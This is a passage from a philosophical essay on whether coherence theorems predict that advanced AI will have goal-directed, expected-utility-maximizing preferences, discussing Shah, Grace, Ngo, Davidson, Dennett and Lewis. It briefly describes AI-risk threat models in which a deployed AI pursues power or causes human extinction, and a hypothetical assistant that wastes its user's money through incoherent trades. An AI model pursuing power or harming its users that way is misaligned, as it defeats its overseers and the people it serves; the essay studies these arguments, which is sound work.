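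The dilemma threatens the view, which philosophers trace to David Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself and reason requires only that our preferences be consistent. Mamou recounts Broome's argument that if transitivity places no constraint on preferences, this moderate view becomes an extreme one that permits any set of preferences.

### Broome's remedy

According to Filipović, Broome proposed that we should split an outcome in two when, and only when, the difference between the two versions would justify preferring one of them. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, it is rational for Maurice to care whether he stays at home as a coward, and we may split the outcome. If it is not rational for Herb to care which other shares are on offer, Fiat shares are a single outcome and his preferences are circular.

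The rule lets us attach times to the fruit trader's preferences only if the trader has a reason to prefer different fruits at different times. Someone may reasonably want coffee at breakfast and not at midnight, but it is harder to see why anyone would want a banana, then a carrot and then an apple at times chosen to match a dealer's offers.

The usual objection is that we cannot apply this rule without already knowing which preferences are rational. Buchak (2009) reports José Luis Bermúdez's version in a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*. We need a theory of rational choice to tell us whether a preference between two outcomes is rational, but we also need to know that before we can complete the theory. The axioms cannot supply the answer, since they deal only with how preferences fit together. Broome accepted that his rule brings in a substantive standard of rationality,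 because he was arguing that consistency is not enough.

Some cases are difficult even for someone who accepts such a standard. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice expects to feel silly rather than cowardly if he stays at home, because he would watch a documentary about mountains after turning down a trip to see real ones. It is unclear whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to split the outcome. If it is, we need to explain why Herb's hatred of certain pairings is not.

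Dreier tried to avoid a substantive standard by allowing finely distinguished outcomes but requiring people to be consistent even about choices they could never face. Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he must also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that last choice, because turning down the mountains makes staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it. If he would still pick the mountains, his preferences are intransitive. Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test just by having the right preferences about imaginary choices, and would seem no less confused. An observer trying to predict a machine also could never learn such preferences from the machine's choices.

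Even if we accept Broome's rule, Maurice can lose money. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a dealer a little to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to stay at home instead. The dealer then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time and ends up with the trip he started with. Broome thought this treatment of Maurice was unfair, and compared it to stealing his shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the dealer has no information that Maurice lacks and uses only Maurice's preferences. Dealers trade in coarse outcomes, such as trips and shares, so transitive preferences over finer outcomes do not protect a customer from these losses.

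Broome's rule is also poorly suited to forecasting. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. Offered a choice between saving 200 people and a one-third chance of saving all 600, most chose to save 200. Offered a choice between losing 400 lives and a one-third chance of losing none, most chose the gamble, although the options were the same as before. As Buchak says, a theory of how people ought to choose should treat the two descriptions as one outcome, but a theory that predicts what they will choose should treat them as two. A forecaster needs to know which differences a machine will respond to, whether or not it is rational to care about them.

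To make a claim that behaviour could refute, a forecaster can choose one way of describing outcomes before seeing the behaviour and stick to it, as Davidson and his colleagues did when they described the outcomes of their gambles as sums of money. It doesn't have to be the only correct description. The forecaster must then give some reason to expect the machine to satisfy the axioms under that description, and the representation theorem doesn't provide one.

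### Risk and counterfactual behaviour

Shah does not think that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is empty. Its continuity and independence axioms are about gambles, and his construction doesn't include choices between gambles with known probabilities. If the agent knows what each action will lead to, these axioms have nothing to apply to, and the main remaining requirement is that its preferences over outcomes be transitive. An agent choosing under risk can also violate continuity or independence. For example, people's usual choices between the Allais gambles violate independence if outcomes are defined as sums of money.

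Those answers can also maximize expected utility if we describe the outcomes more finely. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million might be much worse than ordinarily ending up with nothing. Suppose it has a utility of −5, while ordinary nothing has 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.5. The certain million then beats the 90% chance of $5 million, which has an expected utility of only 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.85. In the other pair, where neither option is certain, the 45% chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.675 and beats the 50% chance of $1 million, which has 0.5. So unless we hold the description of outcomes fixed, choices under risk can't refute the claim that someone satisfies the axioms.

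Shah says that the theorem can be more interesting when outcomes are snapshots of the world at a particular time, not entire histories. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utilities would take that form, and such utilities leave out some things that matter to us. For example, the utility of a snapshot doesn't depend on how the world reached its present state, so keeping a promise and breaking it get the same utility if both lead to the same result.

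In the discussion of Shah's essay, a critic argued that his construction works less well if we specify everything a system would do in situations that never arise. Shah agreed that saying a system maximizes expected utility is not vacuous when we know this counterfactual behaviour. But he maintained that coherence arguments do not imply a risk from AI without further assumptions about the world or the system's utilities.

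Counterfactual behaviour adds content when it lets us compare the same outcomes across different choices. A policy already gives an action for every history, including those that never occur, but that is not enough on its own. Maurice may only ever face one choice, between home and Rome, but we can ask what he would do if the options were Rome and the mountains, or the mountains and home. His answers can form a cycle if "home" refers to the same outcome each time, but not if we allow it to refer to a different outcome depending on the alternative.

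The critic gave the example of an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food. Its resources are limited, so coherence theorems should have some implications for how it would swim if it used those resources efficiently, and we could observe whether it swims that way. Shah agreed that when we study a particular system, it is often obvious what to count as a limited resource, and that the theorems then have content. He was objecting to arguments that assume only that a system is intelligent.

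### A problem that needs no theory of mind

Shah's construction does not depend on any view about what preferences are. It would work even if preferences were inner states that we could read off a machine's circuits, and it also works for things that have no preferences. For example, it gives a rock a utility of 1 for lying still. An interpretationist would not conclude from this that the rock wants to lie still. The utility function is just a list of what the rock does, with a 1 beside each entry, so we have to know what the rock will do before we can write the list.

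Interpretationists doubt the forecast because of constitutive rationality, the thesis that being largely rational is part of having preferences. This reason for doubt remains even if we fix the outcomes beforehand. Suppose an engineer counts only the fruit and pennies a machine holds at the end of the day as outcomes, and the machine then pays to trade round the dealer's loop. Its behaviour refutes the claim that its choices among those outcomes would satisfy the axioms. But an interpretationist can still deny that the machine has circular preferences and attribute the trades to a mistake or a change of taste.

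## The argument that the coherence forecast is empty, premise by premise

Suppose an interpretationist watches a machine pay to trade round the dealer's loop and calls it a mistake. If she would say the same about any circular trades, nothing the machine did could convince her that its preferences were incoherent. It is then hard to see what she would learn from the forecast that they will be coherent. We can turn this worry into an argument:

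1. A system has only the preferences that a charitable interpretation attributes to it.
2. A charitable interpretation attributes only coherent preferences.
3. So if an AI has preferences, they are coherent, whatever the AI does.
4. A claim that holds whatever an AI does predicts nothing about what it will do.
5. So the forecast that advanced AI will have coherent preferences predicts nothing.

The argument that the coherence forecast is empty depends on what preferences are, unlike Shah's argument that any behaviour fits some utility function. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* opens with a forecast much like Yudkowsky's, that powerful agents will appear coherent to us. But an interpretationist would expect anything that has preferences to appear largely coherent to its interpreters, even if it is weak.

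The argument doesn't apply to a forecast only about a machine's choices among outcomes specified in advance, such as sums of money. But Omohundro argued that incoherent systems lose by their own standards, and a system has standards of its own only if it has preferences or something like them.

### Two parked cars

A realist would deny that a system has only the preferences that a charitable interpretation attributes to it. Grace (2021) makes this reply to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that whether an actor is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer who finds a way to make its behaviour look coherent has not shown that the actor is coherent.

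Grace imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is enjoying the time together. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. Grace thinks a single agent can also contain mechanisms that work against each other, even while its outward behaviour fits some consistent set of preferences.

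Grace gives the example of a software assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It offers to pay $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 for a membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, a dollar more than at the start, and can't attend the morning classes. We could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to things, or likes talking to the salesperson. But perhaps it wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these aims inconsistently from one comparison to the next. If so, Grace says, it is incoherent, no matter how well the other explanations fit.

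Interpretationists can accept most of this. They attribute preferences based on what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it has done, and Grace's examples differ in what would happen in other circumstances. If one partner in the second car gave in, that couple would leave at once. An assistant that likes agreeing to things would accept a membership at $50, and one that wants to save money would probably refuse. So the examples show that a short stretch of behaviour can mislead an interpreter, which interpretationists already believed. The two views would have to disagree only about systems that behaved alike in every possible circumstance but differed internally.

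### Health points

Commenting on Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that she had not said which internal features count as preferences. A footnote in the essay suggested that it depends on something like whether a feature tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo sympathized, because he thought we know too little about how minds work to define preferences without mentioning behaviour. But if we have to extract preferences from behaviour, Shah's construction applies again. Grace had also claimed that anything with even weak goals has reason to become an expected-utility maximizer. Without calling this false, Ngo said he didn't know what it meant for a real system and didn't think anyone else did either.

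He compared utility to the health points in computer games, where a character dies when its health points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, for instance that having more is always better in a certain class of games. People also die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points or that the theorems apply to them. Defining a person's health points as an internal feature, namely their tendency to die in a range of circumstances, wouldn't help, because that only redescribes their behaviour.

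Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, thought the analogy favoured Grace. He imagined a proof that doctors deciding which patients to treat first do best if they use a quantity with certain properties. Each patient has some amount of it, a patient who reaches zero very probably dies, and similar injuries take away similar amounts, so that a bullet in the thigh takes five points from anyone. He said this would be a great advance in our understanding of health, even if the proof took the notion of damage for granted.

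Ngo agreed that health points could help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists. But he expected problems if people used them to design an artificial liver, because an engineer who aimed for the liver with the most health points would learn nothing about cells, tissues or metabolic pathways. He thought that people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make a similar mistake, and that they would do better to study the roles that concepts, instincts and desires play in thinking.

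Kokotajlo's imaginary doctors would have learned something about people, because a bullet in the thigh might have taken five points from one patient and fifty from the next. So a quantity defined by its effects can have predictive content, as long as the same numbers work from case to case. Ngo's objection counts against anyone who says that a machine has preferences beyond its behaviour but cannot say what those preferences are. It doesn't show that preferences attributed on the basis of behaviour are useless for prediction.

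A realist could also do without the word "preference" by drawing on Grace's footnotes. She writes that if a creature's attitudes are incoherent, it may be misleading to call them preferences, which is close to Davidson's view. She would rather think of them as decision criteria, such as "given X and Y, choose X". A machine's program could contain three such criteria that form a circle. An engineer who found them could forecast that the next version will contain no such circles, and could check. An interpretationist might insist that the machine never had preferences about those three options, but the engineer's forecast would be just as informative. Ngo's objection is more serious when nobody understands a system well enough to identify its decision criteria.

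### How much incoherence charity allows

The claim that a charitable interpretation attributes only coherent preferences goes further than the principle of charity, which requires only that the interpreter find the system largely rational. Davidson's defence of charity in *Mental Events* (1970) allows for error. He argued that we can accuse someone of a mistake only against a background of things they have got right, because if they seem confused about everything, there is nothing left for them to be confused about. He also thought that no simple theory would make a real person entirely consistent, so an interpreter has to compromise, and there may be no objective grounds for choosing one compromise over another.

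Some of the incoherence we tolerate is systematic. Lee mentions the endowment effect, the finding that people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Someone might want $7 for a mug they would not have bought for $4. Experimenters can exploit this to make people express circular preferences, but we don't conclude that these people have no preferences about mugs and money.

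An incoherence can also be small enough for an interpreter to tolerate and still do a lot of damage. Suppose a trading machine deals in 100 goods, which form 4,950 pairs. Its choices fit a single ranking, except that apples, bananas and carrots, which are adjacent in that ranking, form the fruit trader's circle. Reversing one choice would remove the circle, so 4,949 of the 4,950 choices fit a coherent ranking. It would be very odd to deny that this machine has preferences. Yet a dealer who discovered the circle could take three pence from the machine on every round until its money ran out.

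An interpretationist might say that the machine's preferences are nearly coherent. The argument then shows only that an AI with preferences will have largely coherent ones, and we still need to find out whether a dealer could exploit it. Or, like Buchak's interpreter, she might attribute the nearest coherent ranking to the machine and treat one of the three fruit choices as a lapse. Its preferences are then perfectly coherent, but it still loses three pence a round, and its owner can't tell from their coherence whether it will keep making that lapse.

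If the dealer kept going for a million rounds, nearly everything the machine had ever done would be part of the loop, and the interpreter might decide that it had liked swapping fruit all along. Davidson would have allowed this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains that he thought interpretation is always ongoing, because we never have all the evidence and new evidence may lead to a better account of what someone did earlier. The new interpretation may well be right, but an interpreter who revises this way after every surprise won't have predicted any of them.

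### Claims that are true whatever happens

Grace objects that Shah argues in terms of logical implication when probability is what matters. Even if coherence excludes no behaviour, it could make some behaviour less likely. Suppose we learn that a die is loaded so that it lands on six half the time. Any series of ten rolls is still possible, but the probability of getting no sixes in ten rolls drops from about 16% to about 0.1%.

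This is a good reply to anyone who says that a forecast is empty because it is compatible with every behaviour. But it doesn't affect the premise that a claim predicts nothing if it holds whatever an AI does. "The die is loaded" is compatible with every series of rolls, but it is false if the die is fair. "If an AI has preferences, they are coherent" is supposed to be true in every case, because of what preferences are. Let T be a claim that is certain to be true whatever happens, and let b be some behaviour. Then

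P(b given T) = P(b and T) / P(T) = P(b) / 1 = P(b).

Learning T does not change the probability of anything the machine might do.

We can still use such a claim to draw conclusions from other things we know. Seven boxes of twelve eggs certainly contain 84 eggs. A shopkeeper can't work out from this alone what is in the storeroom, but if he knows that it holds seven full boxes, he can predict that he will find 84 eggs there.

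### Length and rigidity

The forecast that advanced AI will have coherent preferences combines two claims. The first, the coherence conditional, is that if an AI has preferences, they are coherent. The second, an attribution claim, is that advanced AI will have preferences, in the sense that preferences will explain its behaviour well. The argument's third step concerns only the coherence conditional, which is also true of apples because they have no preferences. So even if the conditional is empty, it doesn't follow that the forecast is empty.

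Davidson's comparison with measurement helps to separate the two. We saw that he compared preferences to weight. In *Mental Events*, he works through the case of length, starting from two principles:

- If x is longer than y and y is longer than z, then x is longer than z.
- If x passes a certain test against y, then x is longer than y.

He doesn't specify the test, but we might lay two rods side by side with their left ends level and see which sticks out on the right. Suppose rod a sticks out past b, b past c, and c past a. The second principle implies that a is longer than b, b than c, and c than a. The first then implies that a is also longer than c, which is impossible because two rods can't each be longer than the other. So the principles together imply that we will never find three such rods, which is a strong claim about the world.

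If we seem to have found rods that violate the transitivity of "longer than", we could give up transitivity, but then we could no longer assign lengths to anything. We could say that the test was a bad one, but then it is unclear what we had meant by "longer". Or we could say that the rods were not rigid. Davidson thinks it is a mistake to suppose that we must choose one of these answers. He refuses to divide the principles into those true by definition and those learned from experience. In his view, they jointly make up part of our idea of a system of rigid physical objects.

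Even so, we have to examine an object to find out whether it is rigid, like a steel rod, or stretchy, like a strip of chewing gum. If we measured three strips of gum while pulling on them, we might well get a circular result, but nobody would take this as evidence against the transitivity of length. We would say that gum doesn't keep its length well enough for the measurements to mean much. If a steel rod measured 30 centimetres this morning, though, we can predict that it will stick out of a vase 20 centimetres deep this afternoon. We can't infer from the transitivity of length that the rod is rigid, but once we know that it is, we can use transitivity to work out how it will compare with other rods.

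Davidson says that we can attribute an attitude to someone only as part of a workable theory of their beliefs, desires, intentions and decisions, just as we can assign a length to an object only if a comprehensive theory holds of objects of that sort. In a later paper, which Lee quotes, he calls consistency constitutive of the "range of applications" of concepts such as belief and desire. On this view, consistency determines what these concepts apply to, but doesn't guarantee that they apply to any given machine. Davidson recognized that an interpreter may fail even with a human being.

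The attribution claim can therefore have plenty of predictive content. Suppose a machine chooses between ten kinds of fruit, two at a time. There are 45 pairs and two possible choices for each, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of choice. Only about 3.6 million of these fit a ranking without ties. If we learn that the machine has some stable ranking of this kind and chooses by it, we can rule out all but about one in 9.7 million of the patterns, even without knowing the ranking. If we then see it choose a mango over a pear and a pear over a plum, we can predict that it will choose a mango over a plum.

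These predictions depend on our describing the outcomes in advance, here as kinds of fruit, and on the machine having a stable ranking. The coherence conditional doesn't establish whether it has one.

Davidson expected predictions about behaviour to be less precise than predictions about, say, steel rods. If a rod is slightly longer on a hot day, a physicist can add temperature to the theory and keep refining it in physical terms. Davidson thought that generalizations linking the mental and the physical cannot be refined into strict laws this way. They are only roughly true, or hold with some probability, or contain generous escape clauses. Someone who wants a coffee will usually buy one, unless they have just decided to save money or didn't notice the café. He still thought that when a pattern has usually held, we often have good reason to expect it in other cases. A generous escape clause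 weakens a prediction but needn't remove all of its content.

### Whether a machine cares about anything

Shah's reply to Grace depends on a similar distinction. He accepted the coherence argument if one first assumes that a system cares about things, and that these things are likely to be fairly simple. But that assumption already gives the system goals. Shah said he used to hear people go straight from superintelligence to the axioms, and from there to an AI that pursues power and kills us all, without giving any reason to think it would care about anything.

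On balance, Shah thought it reasonable to assume that superintelligent AI would care about things, but he said this seemed to depend on how people built it. For example, he found it plausible that an expert system, which answers questions by applying a store of specialist knowledge, would not care about anything even if it were superintelligent. He also thought it "at best questionable" to describe GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, as caring about things.

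Grace responded that a system can have goals weakly or strongly. It weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She had meant coherence arguments to explain only why a system that weakly has goals would come to strongly have them. Shah agreed that this argument makes sense but did not know how strong the effect would be. He thought the step from being intelligent to weakly having goals was a relatively weak part of the case for AI risk.

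For an interpretationist, even the statement that a system weakly has goals is an attribution claim. Grace wondered whether a system might count as weakly having goals just because it does something. The twitching robot does something, but attributing a goal to it explains its twitches no better than saying that it twitches. GPT-4's answer about "Marion Starlight" is better evidence, but only that a language model had a particular intention in one conversation, which is much weaker than having lasting goals.

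### Predictability in new situations

Shah raised a further problem for cases where attributing goals to an AI explains everything we have seen it do. He raised it in the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021). Following Dennett, the essay equates being an agent with being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, and denies that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent.

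Shah mostly agreed with this as an account of what people mean by "agency", but thought it left a gap in the argument for AI risk. According to that argument, an AI will do something new after deployment that leads to human extinction. The usual explanation is that the AI is an agent with the wrong goal. But if "it is an agent" means only that we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing goals to it, we need a reason to expect this method to work in the new situation. We may have made many successful predictions, but none concerned circumstances in which the AI could cause human extinction.

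For example, suppose we have tested a trading machine with a thousand honest dealers, and each time it bought the cheapest fruit on offer. We might say that it wants to spend as little as possible, or that it habitually takes the lowest-priced offer and has no view about its total spending. Both accounts fit all thousand tests, but they predict different behavior when a dishonest dealer offers a series of cheap swaps that would leave the machine with the fruit it started with. If it wants to spend as little as possible, it should refuse the first swap, but if it only has the habit, it may pay for every one.

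Shah suggested that we might find helpful evidence by looking at the details of how a system works, extrapolating trends from existing systems, or analysing inductive biases. These biases are a learning system's tendencies to learn some patterns rather than others when several fit its training data equally well.

jbkjr replied that we can require an attribution to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar situations, as well as in those we have already observed. We would want a model that meets this standard to match the processes that produce the behaviour as closely as possible, which takes further assumptions about the system's design and inductive biases. But jbkjr saw these assumptions as adding to Dennett's account of agency rather than replacing it, because people are worried that AI will fail in ways that look goal-directed to them. Shah agreed with all of this.

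If preferences have to explain unseen behaviour as well as observed behaviour, then the claim that the trading machine wants to spend as little as possible is partly a claim about how it would treat the dishonest dealer. So we can't cite that preference as independent evidence that it will refuse the swaps. For independent evidence, we could look in its program for something that tracks total spending, or offer it a few dishonest swaps for small stakes before trusting it with more money. Similarly, we know that a steel rod will lengthen slightly in the sun and melt in a furnace because people have studied steel. We couldn't have worked this out by reasoning about the transitivity of length.

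## What limits the preferences an interpreter may attribute

An interpreter can make a claim about a machine's preferences fit whatever the machine does if she may add any mistake, change of taste or odd desire she likes. Attributions can support forecasts only if something limits them. Dennett required attributions to predict behaviour more efficiently than a list of the behaviour would. Lewis favoured natural contents over gerrymandered ones, and computer scientists often ask for the simplest explanation.

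### Shorter than a list

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains his requirement with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. We can always transmit such a picture by listing the colour of each dot, which takes one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per dot. If the picture consists of black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and then listing the strays takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

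Suppose a machine has chosen 100 times between a larger and a smaller pile of apples, and took the larger pile 96 times. Listing its choices takes 100 bits. Assume that stating the rule "takes the larger pile" takes 20 bits. The four exceptions could fall among the 100 choices in 3,921,225 ways, so identifying them takes log₂(3,921,225), or about 22 bits. The rule and its exceptions then take about 42 bits, plus at most 7 more to state that there are four exceptions.

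If the machine had tossed a coin each time, the rule would have fitted about 50 choices. Naming 50 exceptions takes 96 bits, so the full description would take 116 bits, more than the list. Under this encoding, the rule with its exceptions is shorter than the list when there are at most 26 exceptions.

The list doesn't help us predict choice 101. With the rule, we can predict that the larger pile will be chosen and expect to be wrong about 4% of the time. We can also be confident that the pattern isn't a fluke, because there are only about a million rules of 20 bits, and the chance that any of them would fit 96 or more of 100 coin tosses is less than one in 10¹⁷. But to make the prediction, we must also assume that whatever produced the pattern is still operating. James McAllister, a philosopher of science, accordingly finds two criteria in Dennett's account, economy of description and projectability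 (whether a pattern extends to new cases).

Dennett's requirement rules out Shah's utility function, which assigns 1 to whatever a machine does, because for a machine whose behaviour has no simpler pattern, that function is as long as a list of the behaviour. The requirement also limits how far an interpreter can go to rescue a favourite interpretation. If she explains each surprise by a new change of taste, every change makes her description longer, and eventually a list of the behaviour would be shorter.

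Dennett's standard does not rule out incoherence, however. For the machine that chooses between ten kinds of fruit, naming one of the 3.6 million rankings takes about 22 bits, while listing its choices between all the pairs takes 45. If the machine follows a ranking except for one reversed pair, which creates the fruit trader's circle, naming that pair adds between 5 and 6 bits, and the total is still well below 45. This shorter description makes the pattern real by Dennett's standard, and it lets us predict the circular trades, which a dealer could exploit as a money pump.

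Attributing beliefs and desires can save far more calculation than this. One of Dennett's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Mathematicians have proved that such cells can form a general-purpose computer, so a big enough grid could play chess. If we took the intentional stance towards the grid, as we would towards any chess computer, we would sometimes be wrong about its next move, but we would avoid calculating the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

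Dennett also thought two interpretations could both pass his test and still disagree. Suppose the machine's four exceptions came at choices 13, 38, 63 and 88. Jones treats them as noise and always bets on the larger pile. Brown notices that they are 25 choices apart and bets on the smaller pile at choice 113. We can wait and see who wins that bet. But Dennett also imagined rivals whose successes and failures balance out over the long run, with no pattern that either could use to improve. He thought there might then be no deeper fact about which of them had described the person's real beliefs, even if they disagreed about something as serious as whether she would kill herself. This is a problem for a forecaster who cares most about a rare case, such as how a machine will treat its first dishonest dealer.

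### Natural contents

The length of a rule depends on the language in which we write it. Let "larmall" mean "larger, up to choice 100, and smaller after that". The rule "takes the larmall pile" has the same four exceptions as "takes the larger pile", but it implies the opposite forecast for choice 101. In English the larmall rule is longer and looks contrived, because we have to mention the switch to define "larmall". In a language where "larmall" is a basic word and "larger" needs a definition, "takes the larger pile" would be the longer rule.

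Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are more eligible to be what someone's words or thoughts are about. Larger piles have something in common whenever we come across them, whereas larmall piles share only the definition. So if both contents fit a machine's behaviour, we should attribute a desire for larger piles. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) explains that Lewis thought some combinations of beliefs and desires could never be anyone's, because a more favoured combination would always fit the same behaviour. Lewis's standard differs from Broome's rule for splitting outcomes, which depends on what it is rational to care about.

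A forecaster can use naturalness to choose which language to count bits in, but this helps only if the machine draws the same distinctions as she does. If an engineer knows that an update scheduled for just after choice 100 will swap the machine's labels for the two piles, she should bet on the larmall pile, even though "larmall" is an unnatural word.

### What no choice could reveal

Even if we knew what someone would do in response to any evidence, we might not be able to tell what they want. Elliott reconstructs an argument of Lewis's for this conclusion. Imagine that Karl can donate money to a distant village, and that nothing he ever sees or hears will depend on how many wells the village digs with it. Here are two interpretations of Karl, using Elliott's numbers. Each probability is Karl's probability that he donates and the village digs that many wells.

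| Wells | Probability, first interpretation | Value, first interpretation | Probability, second interpretation | Value, second interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Two | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Three | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On the first interpretation, Karl wants the village to have more wells and thinks three is the likeliest number. On the second, he is sure it won't dig three and would rather it didn't. To find the expected value of donating, we divide by 0.6, the total probability that he donates:

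(0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7

(0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 7

The donation has the same value to him under each interpretation. This will remain true whatever he learns, since he gets no evidence about the number of wells. Lewis relied on principles of humanity to exclude the stranger interpretation. Elliott remarks that Lewis gave little argument that such principles would rule out enough interpretations.

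Someone who only wants to predict Karl's choices can use either interpretation. The difference matters if something other than evidence changes his beliefs but not his values, as when an engineer edits a machine's memory. Donating would be worth 4.5 to Karl if he had the first interpretation's values and acquired the second's beliefs, and 6 if he had the second's values and acquired the first's beliefs. So an engineer planning such an edit would need to know which interpretation was right, and she couldn't learn this by watching the machine's choices beforehand.

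Many philosophers have thought that representation theorems solve this problem, because some of them derive a single set of probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. Elliott replies that we can't learn enough of an agent's preferences from its choices to apply the theorems. Suppose Karl could do a hundred different things this evening, and goes out for Thai food because he likes that best. To find out whether he prefers the 83rd option to the 84th, we might ask what he would do if they were his only options. But he would have to believe that the other 98 were impossible, and it is hard to imagine him believing that without a drastic change in his picture of the world, so his choice would reflect the new picture rather than his current one.

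Elliott allows that small restrictions on someone's options need not change their beliefs much. This helps anyone testing a machine that routinely chooses between two items, because offering it a new pair won't change its beliefs about anything else.

### Three ways for a theorem to fail

In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) make a broader case against using these theorems in interpretation. They assume there is a fact about what a person, Karla, believes and wants, and ask whether a radical interpreter could use decision theory to discover it. They argue that every existing theorem fails in at least one of three ways: it leaves her beliefs underdetermined, it does not apply to ordinary people, or it depends on information the interpreter cannot access.

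Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which both Davidson and Lewis relied on, also faces underdetermination. Its axioms are comparatively undemanding, but preferences that satisfy them fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider two propositions about Karla. One is that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, and the other is that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen. Suppose she gives the London proposition a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 2, and the Copenhagen one a probability of 0.24 and a utility of 1, on Jeffrey's scale, where a certain truth has a utility of 0. We can construct a rival interpretation by multiplying every proposition's probability by 1 + 0.5u, where u is its utility, and dividing its utility by the same factor. As long as every utility is above −2, this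 leaves all of Karla's preferences unchanged. The London proposition now has a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 1, and the Copenhagen one a probability of 0.36 and a utility of about 0.67. The rival interpretation therefore reverses which of the two propositions Karla considers more likely.

Stronger axioms would remove this ambiguity, but they would also make the theorem inapplicable. For every consequence, Savage's theorem requires Karla to have preferences about an act that would produce it whatever happens. If she thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must have preferences about an act with the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. It is hard to see how anyone could perform such an act or take it seriously as an option. If having beliefs and desires required preferences like these, ordinary people would have no beliefs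 or desires.

Other theorems require information the interpreter can't get. Richard Bradley's extension of Jeffrey's theory determines Karla's probabilities if we know her preferences between conditionals. For example, she might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice between meals will show which conditional she prefers. James Joyce's version of the theory adds facts about which propositions she is more confident in, and we can't work those out from her preferences.

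Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that Lewis's appeal to naturalness doesn't help here, because neither assignment of probabilities to the snow has to be more natural than the other.

The trilemma counts against deducing everything about a mind from physics and decision theory. It is a weaker objection to predicting choices, because Jeffrey's rival interpretations agree on all of Karla's preferences. An experimenter can also avoid part of the problem by stating the odds of a gamble, as in Ramsey's method. Davidson eventually rejected that method for radical interpretation because the interpreter would need to know that the subject understands the description of the gamble. Someone who describes gambles to a language model in English also assumes that the model understands the descriptions.

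### The bank machine and the bank teller

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that even if someone's preferences satisfied the axioms and a theorem yielded a single set of probabilities and utilities, these need not be the person's real degrees of belief and desire. Similarly, a cash machine can be represented as a human teller without being one.

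They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his dispositions to act, unchanged. Holmes now believes that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler and wants her in danger, yet he chooses to keep her safe. The theorem would still assign him his old beliefs and desires.

An interpretationist would say that this couldn't happen, because if Holmes would act exactly as before in every circumstance, the best interpretation of him hasn't changed, and so neither has his mind. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate a reply like this and answer that it adds an assumption to the theorem. I think both sides can be right, because interpretationism links the theorem to the mind, but the theorem is no evidence for interpretationism.

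Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma for any assumption of this kind. If it is an empirical claim that people's choices reveal their beliefs and desires in the way the theorem requires, the evidence is against it. Many people will cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could explain this by saying that they especially enjoy a bargain on groceries. But if we count every habit and impulse as part of someone's utilities, the claim that they maximize expected utility becomes trivial. If we instead define "degree of belief" and "utility" as whatever numbers the theorem yields, we have no reason to think that these numbers correspond closely to what people believe and want.

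They also consider the weaker claim that expected utility theory is approximately true of people. They reject it because rival theories of the same generality, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict people's choices more accurately. If a rival theory describes someone's choices more briefly, counting the exceptions it must list, the best pattern in their behaviour by Dennett's test may be one that violates the axioms.

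### Goals and errors

The 42-bit description of the apple machine treats its four smaller piles as exceptions to a rule but doesn't specify whether they were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity can't settle questions like this, even for an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation.

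They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores actions according to what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, bias and carelessness. A pair fits the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy, they construct three pairs that fit:

- On a rational reading, R gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
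- On an anti-rational reading, R gives −1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- On a goalless reading, R gives 0 to everything, and the planner produces the same policy whatever the reward is.

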